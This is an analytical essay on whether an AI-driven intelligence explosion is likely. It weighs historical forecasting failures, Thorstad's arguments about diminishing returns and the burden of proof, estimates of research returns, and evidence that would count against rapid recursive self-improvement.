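*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a cycle of "AI springs", when optimism and funding rise, and "AI winters", when both fall. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the Perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write and reproduce itself. In 1961 Shannon confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years, though he was more cautious two years later. But in 1969 Minsky and Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems, and by the mid-1970s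 the British and American governments had cut funding sharply.

Expert systems failed for a different reason in the 1980s. Human experts wrote down the rules they followed, but they also relied on common sense without noticing it, so the programs broke down in unfamiliar situations. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. In 2006 McCarthy summed up the field's first fifty years by saying, "AI was harder than we thought."

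Mitchell thinks the forecasts fail because people are unaware of most of what their minds do. Recognising a face or crossing a crowded pavement feels effortless, so forecasters leave the difficulty out of their estimates. This would push them all towards early dates for as long as some of the difficulty stayed hidden. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, finds that early success has given way to unexpected difficulty in 30-year cycles since 1958. Only two cycles had passed when he wrote, too few to predict a third, but the repeated surprises support Mitchell's view.

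A machine that designs AI would be working on the same problem that proved harder than its human designers expected, and it might run into new obstacles just as they did. Thorstad gives two reasons why such obstacles could stop an intelligence explosion.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but chip research became 18 times less productive, so companies had to put far more effort into it. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too.

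The other reason is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole project. If nine-tenths of a research project becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same speed, the whole project goes only ten times as fast. A hidden difficulty in a small part of AI research can therefore limit an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

Thorstad argues, without relying on missed dates, that the singularity hypothesis requires extraordinary growth, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. They usually imagine machines at least a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks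 we should give such claims a low probability until someone provides strong reasons to believe them, and that showing they are physically possible is not enough.

Thorstad finds the best-known arguments for a singularity weak. Chalmers argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person produced a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Bostrom's model assumes that roughly constant effort kept computers improving at a steady exponential rate, but sustaining that rate took a huge increase in effort.

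Fisher and Severini, in their 2025 study of the historical disagreement over AI, also place a heavy burden on believers in imminent, transformative AI. They must argue that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. This is a fair demand of Kurzweil, who bases his dates on a law of history, but Good's argument requires much less. An intelligence explosion could start in AI research even if every other technology were stagnating.

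The burden of proof also depends on the size of the claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For example, someone who expects AI research to go five times as fast for two years needs far less evidence than someone who expects intelligence to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad's argument works best against the larger claim.

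### Late does not mean slow

Unforeseen difficulty can explain why human-level AI is late, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow once the AI arrives. If building it takes ten times as much research as Good expected, it will arrive later, perhaps by decades. The pace of progress after that depends on whether its improvements speed up later ones by more than the remaining problems slow them down.

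Chan and colleagues describe this balance with r, the return to research effort. It plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k. Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

One analysis of past AI research in three subfields gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. These estimates already allow for ideas getting harder to find, because that was happening in the research they come from, but they are very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses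 a value of 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

Because r is so close to the borderline, an unexpected bottleneck could easily prevent an explosion, so the history of hidden difficulties is a good reason not to be confident of one. It is a weaker reason to rule out very fast progress. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation always took three months and was twice as capable as the last, growth would stay finite, but eight generations in two years would still bring a 256-fold improvement.

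Recent forecasts have also underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. If overestimates are evidence of hidden difficulty, these underestimates should count as evidence that some problems are easier than they look.

Sceptics' models can fail too. Fisher and Severini describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), Jin, Ni and colleagues fitted several such curves to the number of notable AI systems and concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024. Their curves measure the number of systems rather than their capabilities, and METR's report on Anthropic suggests that progress in capabilities has sped up since.

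Progress may be harder than it looks in some areas and easier in others. Much AI research is easy to check, as mathematics is, because researchers can run a new training method and measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving its own software and at similar tasks while the rest of the economy changes slowly. In that case, Good's feedback loop would be real but would not produce the predicted singularity.

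### What would count against an explosion

The clearest evidence against an intelligence explosion would be AI doing most AI research for several years without speeding up progress. To detect this, people would need to track both the share of research that AI does and the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues want companies to report both.

Suppose AI does 90% of the research, the effective research workforce grows tenfold each year, and software efficiency still only triples each year, as it did when people did the work. Then r is about ln 3 ÷ ln 10, or 0.48, well below the 1 needed for an explosion. After three years the workforce would be a thousand times as large, but because of diminishing returns, efficiency would be growing no faster than before.

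A single slow year would be weak evidence, because new models take months to train and companies need time to reorganise around them. Slow progress would also count as evidence only if the supply of computing kept growing at its usual rate, since a chip shortage could offset any speedup from AI. Governments would have to leave the research alone, and the measure of progress couldn't have a maximum score that AI was about to reach.

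People who expect an intelligence explosion could reply that the remaining 10% of the work was the bottleneck. That would be reasonable for a while, but it implies that an explosion should follow once AI can do all of the work. If AI could do all of the research as well and as cheaply as people, and progress still didn't speed up for several years, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow would be wrong.

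An explosion could also start and then die out, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, AI can double the program's efficiency once but not twice. A short spurt would confirm that the feedback exists, but it would also be evidence against the predictions of enormous growth that Thorstad criticises.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to an acceleration that would sustain itself without extra people or computing. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. That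 is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, but the gain per point could also have risen recently above this average.

Outsiders can't yet check this properly, because companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI workers. Full automation may also be some way off. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If that happens, researchers could begin to test Good's claim directly.
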